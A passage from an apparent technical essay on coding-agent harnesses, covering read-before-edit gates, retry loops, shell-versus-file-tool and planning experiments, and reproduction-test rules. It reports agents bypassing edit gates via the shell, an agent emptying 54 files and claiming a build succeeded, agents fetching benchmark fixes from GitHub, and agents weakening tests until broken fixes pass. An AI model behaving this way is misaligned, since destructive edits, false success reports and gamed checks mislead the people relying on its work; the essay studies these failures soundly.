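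*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that each model usually has a point beyond which opening more files is a sign that it is struggling. It also looked at 63 tasks that SWE-agent failed and Agentless, a system with a fixed sequence of steps, solved. SWE-agent was more than twice as likely to make five or more edits in a row when it failed as when it succeeded. A long run of edits without reading or testing may be a more useful warning than few reads, though hard tasks could cause both the long runs and the failures.

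### Altimate Code's retry loops

Altimate Code, a coding agent built on the open-source agent OpenCode, refuses an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. It issued 984 such refusals over seven days in late March 2026, all in 11 bursts that averaged 89.5 refusals each. The worst burst had 295 refusals in five minutes. The error message included an instruction to read the file again, but the agent kept resending the edit without doing so.

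The developers first blamed only the agent's behaviour. A few days later, anandgupta42 (2026), in *fix: eliminate stale file race condition*, also found a fault in the gate. Altimate Code compared timestamps by the same rule as OpenDev, with the same 50-millisecond allowance.

The read time came from the computer's clock, and the modification time came from the file system. The two clocks can disagree on network drives and on Linux running inside Windows. The median gap in Altimate Code's logs was 651 milliseconds, thirteen times the allowance.

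Suppose the file system's clock runs 651 milliseconds ahead of the harness's, and the agent edits dates.py at 12:00:00.000. The file gets a modification time of 12:00:00.651. If the harness records the edit as a read five milliseconds later, it gives that read a timestamp of 12:00:00.005. The agent's next edit then fails because the file appears to have changed after the read, although nobody else has touched it.

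Rereading the file a few seconds later would record a later time and clear the fault. So a clock error of this size explains why the gate refused good edits, but it would lead to hundreds of retries only if the agent also failed to reread the file. With a larger clock error, the gate could refuse the edit again even if the agent reread the file as instructed. The logs contained 12 looping sessions, one with 782 retries on a single file.

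On 1 April, anandgupta42 changed the harness to store the file's own modification time at each read. This removes the cause of the problem, because both times now come from the same clock. The same change raised the allowed difference between them to two seconds, which seems unnecessary once the clocks agree. It also makes the gate miss real changes within two seconds of the recorded time, when a formatter is likely to run.

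The code editor Zed has a stricter version. In Feldman's *Fix stale edits*, the harness also stores the file's modification time, but refuses the edit if the current time differs at all. However, Zed lets the agent edit a file with no recorded read.

An edit that passes the gate can also fail because the edit tool can't find the text that the model wants to replace. In *edit tool: "Could not find oldString" failure*, anandgupta42 counted 236 of these errors in Altimate Code in one day. Some of them come from formatters, the agent's own earlier edits, summaries that drop a file's text, and models that invent lines. Here too, the agent often retried with the same wrong text.

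### Reads and edits that the harness doesn't see

A read gate relies on the harness recording every read. RTK, a tool that shortens what an agent sees to save tokens, can intercept a call to the native Read tool and run `rtk read` instead. According to *read before write rules are broken* (2026), a bug report from 3 April, the agent in Claude Code and OpenCode then sees the file's contents, but the harness has no record of a native read and refuses the edit. When the agent tries to read the file again, RTK intercepts that call too, so the agent cannot satisfy the gate.

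The user who reported this got edits working by turning off RTK's version of the read command, but lost the token savings on reads. The user proposed that RTK supply its own edit and write tools, and either skip the gate or keep its own record of reads. Skipping the gate would restore the risk it is meant to reduce. Keeping a record is better, but if RTK shortens the text, the model may still quote lines that don't match the file.

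Edits can bypass the harness as well. Claude Code's checks belong to its Edit and Write tools, and an agent with a shell can change a file with `sed -i` or a short Python script without calling either. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity describes a script containing this line:

`open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))`

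Python opens the file for writing, which empties it, before reading it, so the script transformed an empty text and saved the result. It damaged about 54 source files, reducing many to a single newline, and deleted roughly 6,000 lines. The undo function did nothing, and the user had to restore the project from Git, losing uncommitted work.

A read gate on the shell would not have prevented this, because the agent could have read all 54 files and still written that line. The agent needed to check the result. It reported a successful build, but it had run that build before the script. Trying the script on one file first, or looking at the list of changes afterwards, would have exposed the mistake.

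Since 1 April, according to Anthropic, Claude Code has warned the model when a formatter or linter command changes files the model has already read. A harness could extend this to every shell command by comparing content hashes before and after, and listing the files that changed. This would not stop a bad script, but the agent would learn that 54 files had just become almost empty.

### What to put in a refusal

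An error message should name a remedy that the agent can carry out and that will work. Altimate Code's message named a remedy, but with a large enough clock error, an immediate reread would not have helped. In RTK's case, the agent could not make a native read at all. Feldman handles one such case well. If a file has unsaved changes in the editor, rereading it won't help, so the error tells the agent to ask the user to save it.

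Since agents sometimes ignore the instruction, the harness should also limit retries. Altimate Code's loop detector reacted to three identical calls, but according to anandgupta42 it missed calls that differed slightly in wording. Counting refusals by file and type of error would catch those. Stopping each of the 11 bursts after three refusals would have reduced the number of refusals from 984 to 33. At the limit, the harness could hand the problem to the user, since a fourth identical error is unlikely to help.

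A harness can also avoid much of the problem by returning the current text along with the refusal, as anandgupta42 suggests for failed matches. For dates.py, the error might be:

> The edit was not applied because dates.py has changed since your last read. The current text of lines 30–60 is below. Base your next edit on it. This is refusal 1 of 3 for this file.

The agent then gets the evidence without asking for it, and the harness can record the returned lines as read. For a long file, the harness should return only the lines around the intended edit, to save tokens. It should return nothing from a file the user has barred the agent from reading. The model may still fail to use what it sees, as Engländer's planted solutions showed, and Altimate Code's developers have not published a test of whether the extra text shortens the loops.

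## A study of tools and planning across four models

Logs and bug reports show how read gates fail, but not how the same agent would have done without one. An experiment that Fan and colleagues published in September 2026 comes closer to showing this. They built a harness with parts they could switch on and off. In one comparison, they removed an agent's file tools along with the read gate, leaving only a shell. In another, they removed a written plan that the harness showed the agent before every turn. Each change helped some models and hurt others.

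### The harness and the models

The experiment used three sizes of Nemotron-3, Nvidia's family of open models, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The fourth model was Mistral AI's Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 once per setting, at temperature zero, with a limit of 300 steps.

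Besides tools and planning, Fan and colleagues varied what the harness does when the conversation grows too long. They tested five methods at four context sizes, which makes 20 settings. Another setting switched planning off, and one more gave the model only the shell. Each model therefore had 22 settings on each benchmark, for a total of 176 across all models and benchmarks.

The way long conversations are shortened matters for inspection because it removes text the agent has read. The default method replaces old tool outputs with a short stub and, if that isn't enough, has the model summarise the oldest part of the run. The agent can get an original output back with a tool named recall_event, but models rarely used it. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered the tool, no model called it, and having it did not improve results. The stub also includes a suggestion to read the file again, so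 some agents may have done that instead. The results below all come from the default method with room for 128,000 tokens.

### File tools or a bare shell

With the full set, the agent had a shell and separate tools to read, write, edit, list, find and search files and to fetch web pages. With the shell alone, it had to do all of this by writing commands. It kept the planning tool in both conditions. The table gives the resolution rate and the average cost per task. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the full set by the exact McNemar test, after correction for multiple comparisons.

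| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full set | SWE-bench Verified, shell alone | Terminal-Bench 2.1, full set | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 10.2%*, $0.03 | 13.5%, $0.14 | 3.4%*, $0.02 |
| Nemotron 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 42.4%, $0.35 | 28.1%, $0.28 | 23.6%, $0.41 |
| Nemotron 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 69.4%*, $1.11 | 44.9%, $2.43 | 50.6%, $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 45.4%*, $1.72 | 37.1%, $2.22 | 43.8%, $2.75 |

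Nemotron 30B did badly with only the shell because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call, and its average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. On SWE-bench Verified, 75.4% of its shell-only runs ended without an edit to the project's code, compared with 27.8% when it had the file tools. Most of its loss therefore came from being unable to operate the interface, which has little to do with whether it inspected before acting.

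Limiting Mistral to the shell caused trouble only on SWE-bench Verified, where the share of runs without an edit rose from 1.2% to 32.8%. Failed runs rose from 157 to 273, and roughly three quarters of the increase came from runs that never got to the right file, which went from about 25 to about 113. With every tool available, Mistral already did 71.9% of its work on Terminal-Bench through the shell, against 40.4% on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 39 Terminal-Bench tasks with only the shell and 33 with every tool, which is not a significant difference.

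Nemotron 550B used the shell to do more at once. On SWE-bench Verified, it made 32% fewer tool calls. The largest edit in a typical run grew from 18 lines to 54, and the model returned to files it had already edited 1.5 times per task, down from 4.6. The harness resends the conversation to the model every turn, so runs with fewer turns cost much less.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the shell saves money for capable models, but their figures don't support their claim that it does so especially on command-line tasks. The shell cut Nemotron 550B's cost by about half on SWE-bench Verified but by only 30% on Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, where Mistral's cost rose by 24%. The effect on cost also depends on the agent. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), restricting agents to running code significantly changed the cost of SWE-bench tasks for Codex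 but not for Claude Code.

### Would the result survive a rerun?

Nemotron 550B's gain of 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified is 18 tasks, from one run in each condition. The gain was statistically significant, but a similar difference in another experiment was not significant once two runs were combined. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a small harness whose only tool is a shell, and then repeated many of the runs unchanged. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart in the first run. In the second they were 3.4 points apart, which was significant even after correction. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant. Nemotron's gain could also shrink with more runs.

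The large losses, of 15 and 23 points, are far outside the variation between runs, but they may be peculiar to these two models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has only slightly more parameters than the smallest Nemotron, resolved 69.7% of a 445-task subset of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code. In two runs with only a shell, it resolved 71.5% and 70.3%. Across the four models that Liu and Han tested on this larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. So a small model can work well with only a shell, presumably if its training included enough shell work.

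### What the shell comparison shows about the read gate

Switching from the full set to the shell removes the read gate, which in this harness requires a read of the whole file, but it changes several other things at the same time:

- **Diagnostics.** After an edit to a Python file with the file tools, the harness runs a quick check for syntax errors and undefined names and adds the findings to the reply. Edits made through the shell don't trigger it.
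- **Instructions.** In both conditions the prompt tells the agent to read a file before changing it. Only the shell-only version also tells it to read the file back afterwards, because nothing else will validate the edit.
- **Search and web access.** The shell-only agent loses the dedicated search tools and the one that fetches web pages.

The shell-only agent therefore no longer has to look before it edits, though it is instructed to look afterward. Even with the full set of tools, the agent can use the shell to bypass the gate. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the interface as a whole, not its individual parts.

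Web access also complicates the comparison. Fan and colleagues left out web search so that agents could not find the published fix for a task, but the full set of tools includes one that opens any web address. When Liu and Han gave DeepSeek and Qwen models network access, 312 of 439 runs fetched the fix from GitHub, and the researchers discarded those results. If Nemotron or Mistral also fetched fixes, they may have done so more often in one condition than in the other.

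A cleaner experiment would keep the tools, prompts and diagnostics identical and change only how the harness responds to an edit of an unread file. The harness would refuse the edit in one condition, and in the other allow it but record that the gate would have refused it. The record would show the largest effect the gate could have. If such edits occurred in 20 of the 500 tasks, the gate could change the outcome of at most those 20, or 4 percentage points, apart from random variation.

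An effect that small would be hard to see in a single pass through the benchmark. Liu and Han calculate that 447 tasks, with one run per condition, are enough to detect a difference of 5.2 points four times out of five. It would be better to run each of the 20 tasks 20 times in each condition. That takes 800 runs, while a single pass through all 500 tasks in each condition takes 1,000. The experiment should also be repeated without the prompt's sentence about reading first, since a model that follows it will rarely trigger the gate.

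Liu and Han also have some indirect evidence from Claude Opus 5, on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators rated as taking the longest. In normal Claude Code, the model passed 36, 35 and 35 of them in three runs. With the editing tools removed, so that it had to edit through the shell, it passed 36 and 37 in two runs. But by then Anthropic had relaxed the gate for newer models, so removing the tools removed only a weak version of the gate.

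They also ran Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from September 2025, when the gate was still strict, and it passed 34 of the 45 tasks. That release did not enable extended thinking by default, which makes the comparison less clear. With 45 tasks, even a difference of 13 points would be significant only about half the time. A strong model apparently doesn't need the gate to do well on these tasks, but the runs can't rule out a benefit of a few points.

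### A plan the agent sees before every turn

For the planning comparison, Fan and colleagues gave the agent a tool called update_plan, which stores a to-do list. The prompt tells the agent to start any task of about three or more steps by writing the list, and to keep exactly one step marked as in progress. The harness adds a reminder if there is no plan, and once there is one, shows it before every turn. For the date bug, the list might be "reproduce the wrong date", "find the parser", "correct it" and "run the tests". In the other condition, they removed the tool, the instructions and the reminders. The model could still plan in its own reasoning, so the experiment tests only the effect of keeping a visible, persistent list.

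| Model | SWE-bench Verified, no plan | SWE-bench Verified, plan | Terminal-Bench 2.1, no plan | Terminal-Bench 2.1, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 13.6%, $0.02 | 25.2%*, $0.09 | 9.0%, $0.08 | 13.5%, $0.14 |
| Nemotron 120B | 46.6%, $0.25 | 44.0%, $0.34 | 28.1%, $0.38 | 28.1%, $0.28 |
| Nemotron 550B | 67.8%, $3.31 | 65.8%, $2.33 | 46.1%, $2.52 | 44.9%, $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 39.3%, $3.71 | 37.1%, $2.22 |

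Only Nemotron 30B's gain on SWE-bench Verified is significant. For the two strongest models, the plan cut the cost on that benchmark by 30% and 32%, while the resolution rate fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points.

To find out why, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every turn of the SWE-bench runs as locating the fault, reproducing it, fixing it, verifying the fix, or something else. Without a plan, Nemotron 30B's median run lasted five turns. It never got beyond looking for the fault in 58.4% of its runs, and it stopped without making an edit in 68.6%. With the plan, the median run lasted 40 turns, and those shares fell to 10.4% and 27.8%.

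A to-do list might have this effect because a run ends when the model sends a message without a tool call. Seeing unfinished steps before each turn may prompt the model to continue. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation against others, such as the extra reminders to use a tool.

The plan led Nemotron 30B to attempt more repairs but did not make those repairs better. With the plan, the model edited the code in about 361 runs and resolved 126 tasks, a success rate of 35% per attempted repair. Without it, the model edited the code in about 157 runs and resolved 68 tasks, a rate of 43%. The extra attempts were probably on harder tasks, since the model had been abandoning those without the plan.

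By contrast, a visible plan evidently didn't keep Nemotron 120B working on its tasks. With the plan, the share of its SWE-bench runs that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%. It resolved 13 fewer tasks, and its cost rose by more than a third. Fan and colleagues note that its runs were about as long with the plan as without it, which fits the lack of a gain but doesn't explain why more of them ended without an edit.

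The two strongest models hardly ever stopped before making an edit, so the plan didn't help with that, but it did shorten their runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the median fell from 108 turns to 74 for Nemotron 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. According to Fan and colleagues, most of the turns eliminated were checks after the edit. Without a list, a model tends to keep testing, but ticking off the last item on a list gives it a clear point to stop.

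So the planning tool reduced how much the strongest models inspected their work, although one might expect it to make an agent more careful. The prompt in both conditions included an instruction to run tests "when appropriate", and the planning instructions did not include a final check. A list that had to end with a check might have had a different effect.

### Were the missing checks redundant?

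Fan and colleagues call the checks that disappeared redundant. If they were, the models should have solved as many tasks without them. With the plan, Nemotron 550B solved 10 fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified and one fewer on Terminal-Bench, and Mistral solved two fewer on each. All four differences are losses, but four differences would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. Each loss is also within the variation Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs.

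That doesn't show that the checks were useless. If Nemotron 550B's outcomes differed between the two conditions on 13% of the tasks, the median that Liu and Han found for plain reruns on their hardest tasks, the 95% interval for the plan's effect would run from a loss of about 5 points (25 tasks out of 500) to a gain of about 1, so the plan may have done no harm.

The number of repeated edits is better evidence that the checks were redundant, because a check that exposes a fault should lead to another edit. Nemotron 550B returned to an already edited file 4.6 times per task both with and without the plan, although its median run was 34 turns longer without it. Mistral did so 3.0 times with the plan and 3.3 times without it. Most of the extra checking therefore seems to have confirmed work the model had already done. A few checks could still have caught faults without noticeably changing the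 average, since one more edit in each of ten tasks would have moved it by only 0.02.

The failed runs give some reason for doubt. GPT-5.5 also assigned each failed SWE-bench run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong. The published percentages convert to these numbers of runs:

| Earliest stage that went wrong | Nemotron 550B, no plan | Nemotron 550B, plan | Mistral, no plan | Mistral, plan |
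|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not get to the right file | 28 | 28 | 31 | 25 |
| Right file, wrong place in it | 27 | 20 | 27 | 26 |
| Wrong or incomplete fix | 92 | 111 | 86 | 94 |
| Fix on target, poor checking | 13 | 12 | 9 | 11 |

The last row barely changes, but that isn't evidence that checking less was harmless, because the row includes only runs whose fix was essentially right. When a model writes a wrong fix and stops before running the test that would have exposed it, the run counts as a wrong fix, because the fix comes before the check. Wrong fixes are the failures that increased, by 19 for Nemotron 550B and by 8 for Mistral. Some of the skipped checks might have caught errors, although with one run per condition the increase could be chance.

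The extra checking was expensive in any case. Without the plan, Nemotron 550B cost $0.98 more per task, or $490 over the whole benchmark. If the ten additional solutions were real, each cost $49. Mistral's runs cost $755 more and produced two additional solutions. These sums use list prices for input and output, with no discount for cached input, so prompt caching would reduce the difference. It would be safer to call these checks "poor value for most tasks" than "redundant", because a team repairing payment software might gladly pay $49 to avoid one wrong fix.

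### How far to trust the labels

The explanation for the shorter runs depends on the accuracy of GPT-5.5's labels. Three people labelled parts of 200 runs, for a total of 15,610 labels. On the turns of SWE-bench runs, they agreed with GPT-5.5 between 92.7% and 99.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.88 and 0.98. The labels for the failure stages were less thoroughly checked, because people reviewed only 50. No two people labelled the same run, so their agreement with each other could not be measured.

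GPT-5.5 was told to label an edit as a fix only if it resolved the bug. Taken literally, this instruction would have put many failed repairs among the runs "without an edit". GPT-5.5 evidently didn't take it literally, since of Nemotron 550B's runs with the plan, 34% failed, but GPT-5.5 found no fix in just 2.4%.

Each turn also gets only one label, and a fix takes precedence over a test, so if a model edits a file and tests it in the same turn, the test isn't counted. More importantly, the verification label covers both the first test of a new fix and the fifth repetition of a test that has already passed. Even accurate labels can therefore show only that the models verified less, not that the verification they dropped was unnecessary. Fan and colleagues also give the phase shares for SWE-bench only as a chart, so there is no exact figure for how much of the reduction was verification.

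These labels derive from *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), which compared 19 agents over 9,374 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation tended to resolve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.50, which seems to favour more checking. However, one agent resolved 78% of tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation.

The correlation doesn't contradict the planning experiment. Better models may test more, so testing would correlate with better results even if the tests contributed nothing. Fan and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the plan, so their experiment gives stronger evidence about cause.

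Among the 19 agents, the strong ones spent 35–37% of their steps on validation whether the correct fix was short or long. This suggests that the surplus checking comes from a fixed habit, which probably leads an agent to check too much on easy tasks and perhaps too little on hard ones. A plan that trims checking on both will save money on the easy tasks but may cause the agent to fail some of the hard ones.

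### Why the effects change direction

Among the Nemotron models, moving to the shell alone changed the SWE-bench Verified score by −15.0 points for the smallest, −1.6 for the middle one and +3.6 for the largest. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were −10.1, −4.5 and +5.6, in the same order. But a model's strength does not by itself determine whether file tools help it. With the full set of tools, Mistral resolved more of SWE-bench Verified than Nemotron 550B, yet it lost 23.2 points without the file tools.

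Each component seems to help models that have the weakness it addresses. File tools help models that can't work through a shell, and a plan helps those that give up early. Both weaknesses are more common in weaker models, but a model's overall strength only roughly predicts them. Mistral's ability to use the shell even seems to depend on the task.

Liu and Han found reversals of this kind between complete harnesses. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two with Qwen3.8-27B on their larger set of tasks, but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest. OpenCode probably fell behind with Qwen because, unlike Claude Code, it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit a length limit. This happened in 34 runs, and all but one of them failed.

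Results from current frontier models show no sign that the shell's advantage keeps growing. On the 391 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three harnesses, it resolved 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference that was not significant after correction. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the harness matters less as models improve. Changing it made a difference of 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 points for Claude 4 Sonnet.

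## Reproducing a bug before fixing it

Fan and colleagues' planning instructions let the model choose the steps. Many bug-repair harnesses instead require the agent to start by reproducing the bug, before it changes the code.

### The fail-then-pass rule

A reproduction script for the date parser needs only a few imports and one line:

`assert parse_date("03/04/2026") == datetime(2026, 4, 3)`

The agent then works in four steps:

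1. It writes the script from the bug report.
2. It runs the script on the unchanged code. The parser returns 4 March, so the script fails.
3. It changes the code.
4. It runs the same script again. If the parser now returns 3 April, the script passes.

The script has to fail before the fix, because one that already passes on the broken program can't show whether a fix worked. It also has to fail because of the bug. A script with a misspelt import fails too, and it may pass once the agent corrects the spelling, even though the bug remains. *Issue2Test* (2025) presents a method for generating reproduction tests that are meant to fail for the reasons described in the issue.

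A reproduction script can fail before a change and pass after it even though the bug remains. Suppose a customer writes: "I entered 03/04/2026 and the confirmation says March 4, 2026. We put the day first here." The agent takes this as a complaint about wording and writes a script that checks for "4 March 2026" in the confirmation. The script fails on the original program. The agent changes the display format, the script passes, and the agent reports success, but the booking is still a month early. If the agent had repaired the parser instead, the confirmation would have shown 3 April and the script would have failed, giving the agent a reason to abandon the correct fix.

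A vaguer script can pass on a bad repair. If it only checks that the result isn't 4 March, it will pass on the correct repair, but also on a change that returns nothing for any ambiguous date.

### Asking for a script and checking it

Most harnesses only prompt the agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it, without enforcing the step. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWE-agent's instructions include a tip to start by replicating the bug. The company Refact.ai uses firmer wording in the prompt it published in *Refact.ai is now the #1 open-source AI Agent on SWE-bench*, which orders the agent to follow "explore -> reproduce -> solve -> check" step by step.

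In a Google study, an agent told to write a reproduction test before fixing a bug often did not. For *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) ran Passerine, the company's internal repair agent, on 120 bugs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 times per bug and prompt. One prompt said "You must first write a reproduction test before you can write the fix" and told the agent to confirm that the test reproduced the bug. Among runs that edited any file, 79% edited a test first, compared with 25% when the prompt asked for a test and a fix in any order. But many runs edited nothing, and only 56% of all runs under the test-first prompt touched a test file.

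A harness can check some of this itself, and designs differ in how much they check:

- Google's agent for writing reproduction tests, which the 2025 paper describes, cannot finish until it has run a test. Any result will do, including a pass on the broken code.
- Passerine's harness can take the test out of the finished patch and run it on the old code. If the test doesn't fail there, the harness rejects the patch. It also runs the test on the repaired code.
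- CoHarden, the system presented in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), forbids changes to the source code until the agent has written a test. It later requires the test to pass with the fix and to fail when the fix is taken out.

*Echo* (Fei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to an agent that only writes tests and has no fix to try them on. The system generates its own candidate patches and checks that the test passes on the patched code. This check can give the wrong result if the patch is wrong.

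### What a perfect test would be worth

In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a correct reproduction test helps an agent that receives it at the start. They ran SWE-agent on 1,243 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two harder successors, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench-Pro. They used GPT-5 on all three benchmarks, the older GPT-4o on Verified, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the other two. In separate runs, they gave the agent one of five kinds of information, extracted from the benchmark's own solution and tests, and told it to trust that information fully.

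The table gives the resolution rate on bug fixes, which made up about two thirds of the tasks, and the average number of files read and test commands run per task.

| Information supplied | Bug fixes resolved | Files read | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Existing tests that must keep passing | 29.2% | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| Places in the code to edit | 37.1% | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Functions the fix should use | 37.7% | 6.5 | 10.1 |
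| Chain of calls around the fault | 39.8% | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Reproduction test | 67.3% | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The reproduction test ranked first for every model and benchmark. It nearly tripled the resolution rate on bug fixes, while the agent read about half as many files and ran fewer than half as many tests. For GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, the average cost per task fell from $0.35 to $0.17. The gain in percentage points must be smaller on that benchmark, since GPT-5 already resolves over 70% of it unaided.

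An agent with a good test evidently needs less of other kinds of inspection. Some of its earlier reading and testing probably went into working out what the issue required.

These gains are a generous upper bound because the supplied tests were the same fail-to-pass tests the benchmark uses for grading. Li and colleagues inspected 50 patches by hand, had GPT-5 label the rest, and found none that merely satisfied the test. When they replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of what the fix had to do, the benefit shrank by only 4 points, so most of it came from the clearer requirement.

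That rules out one kind of leak, but a summary written from the grading tests still reveals to the agent what those tests check. An agent working from the issue alone couldn't reliably write a script that includes details the issue omits, such as the function name in OpenAI's audit.

Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, labelled the sentences of SWE-bench Verified issues by type and removed selected types. Agents benefited less from reproduction steps than from sentences that pointed towards a repair. The importance of the requirement may also explain why this seems to contradict the previous finding. Steps such as "enter 03/04/2026 and press Book" show how to trigger the symptom, while a test also states the correct result, which an agent is more likely to get wrong.

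### How often agents reproduce the bug correctly

Researchers usually call a generated test valid if it fails on the old code and passes once the developers' fix is applied. The agent can't apply this standard while working on the bug, because it doesn't have that fix.

In Google's 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues gave their test-writing agent 80 bugs from the company's issue tracker and 20 attempts at each. The agent wrote at least one test that failed on the old code for 85% of the bugs, but it wrote one that also passed on the true fix for only 28%. So an agent that treats any failing test as a successful reproduction will often be wrong. The researchers also made the task easier by telling the agent which files contained the bug.

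Agents' success rates at reproducing bugs in public code have risen a great deal. On SWT-Bench, which asks for tests that reproduce SWE-bench issues, SWE-agent succeeded on 15.9% in 2024, and a variant instructed to run its tests before finishing succeeded on 18.5%. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, reached about 60% with GPT-5-mini, and CoHarden reached 79% with Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models explain much of the rise, but the later figures also come from a cleaner selection of tasks, and the models may have memorized some of the fixes.

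A valid test may still cover only part of the bug. When Li and colleagues compared agents' own tests with the benchmark's, 20.5% reproduced the issue fully and 55.5% missed some cases. Another 12.5% failed to reproduce it, and in the remaining 11.5%, the agent did not know how to run the project. A test that checks one European date but ignores two-digit years would be among the 55.5% that missed some cases.

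Dividing the work into phases can improve the tests. When *DPIAgent* (2026) did this with three models, scores for how well the tests separate buggy from fixed behaviour rose by 4.0 to 11.7 points. Weaker models gained more because they rarely recovered from a poor first draft, while stronger ones often corrected it on their own.

### Whether the repairs improve

In Google's 2025 study, researchers gave Passerine a valid test for each of the 23 bugs where the agent had produced one. Passerine then found a fix that passed the developers' test for 17 bugs, compared with 13 without the generated tests. The paper describes this as 30% more bugs fixed, but the four extra fixes amount to 5 percentage points across all 80 bugs. Six bugs were newly fixed and two were lost, and eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. The researchers call the result an upper bound because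 they used the true fix to pick out the valid tests.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* shows what happens when the supplied tests vary in quality. Four test generators produced 1,578 tests for SWT-Bench issues, and OpenHands with GPT-5-mini attempted each issue with and without the test. To grade a test, the researchers had a model write variants of the correct fix that looked plausible but were wrong. They then calculated

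laxity = variants that pass the generated test but fail the developers' test ÷ all variants.

A valid test counted as rigorous if its laxity was below 0.202 and as lax otherwise. A test is misaligned if it doesn't go from failing to passing when the true fix is applied, like the script that expected "4 March 2026".

| Supplied test | Number | Resolved without it | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
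| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

The whole benefit came from the rigorous tests. The researchers set the cutoff between rigorous and lax at the median, so the equal numbers of each don't mean that half of all valid tests are lax. An agent can't tell which kind of test it has, so the average gain over all three kinds, about 1.9 points, is more relevant to anyone deciding whether to require a test.

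Tests from a separate generator at least add a second interpretation of the issue. When one agent writes both the test and the fix, the same misunderstanding can affect both. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* reports that, on 433 tasks, the same agent got both wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. The paper attributes the excess to a shared misreading. Difficult bugs could also produce this pattern because they make both the test and the fix harder to write. In either case, a pass on the agent's own test is weaker evidence than it seems.

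Li and colleagues tried to separate the value of the test from the ability of its writer. They let one agent spend up to 50 steps writing a reproduction test and another spend up to 70 steps using it. When a stronger model wrote the test for a weaker one, the weaker model scored 19 to 28 points higher than it did alone. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests by GPT-5 added 26 points to GPT-4o's score. The pair also outperformed the stronger model working alone. But when the same weak model did both jobs, no kind of extracted information added more than 4 points.

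### Does the test have to come first?

In the 2026 Google experiment, the order of writing the test and the fix made almost no difference. The fix passed the developers' test in 17% of patches with the test first, 18% with the fix first and 18% with the order left free. Each figure covers 2,400 attempts, so order is unlikely to have a large effect for this model. Over 20 attempts per bug, an agent asked only for a fix solved about as many bugs as the others. Test-first runs took more steps because the agent had to run its tests and repair broken ones.

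The failed runs partly explain why the extra evidence didn't help. Some agents revised a test until it passed on a broken fix, some abandoned a correct fix after an unrelated test failed, and some got stuck debugging the test and ran out of steps.

An agent can ignore a prompt, so CoHarden's rule against early source edits is a better trial of the procedure. With GPT-5-mini, the rule raised the share of valid tests from 72.7% to 82.6%, but the resolution rate went from 61.4% to 61.0%. Chen and colleagues' prompts for new tests had likewise changed what GPT-5.2 did without changing how many tasks it resolved.

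CoHarden improved repairs only when it combined the early test with a second procedure, called hardening. Once the agent has a test and a fix that satisfy the fail-then-pass rule, a model writes up to 12 faulty variants of the fix. The harness runs the current and previous versions of the test on each variant. If more than a fifth pass the current test but fail the previous one, the agent gets the surviving variants as feedback and has to strengthen the test, revising the fix as needed. This can repeat for up to five rounds. For the date bug, one variant might return 3 April for the exact string "03/04/2026" and leave every other date wrong. The agent could expose it by adding 05/06/2026 to the test.

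With both procedures, GPT-5-mini resolved 69.4% of the tasks, 8.0 points more than when it wrote a test and a fix in the ordinary way. The gain was 6.2 points with GPT-5.4 and 7.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. The cost per task rose from $0.56 to $0.84 with GPT-5-mini and from $13.99 to $18.07 with Opus. Extra effort alone doesn't explain the improvement, since an equally long loop of ordinary self-revision resolved only 63.8%.

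### Using the rule to reject patches

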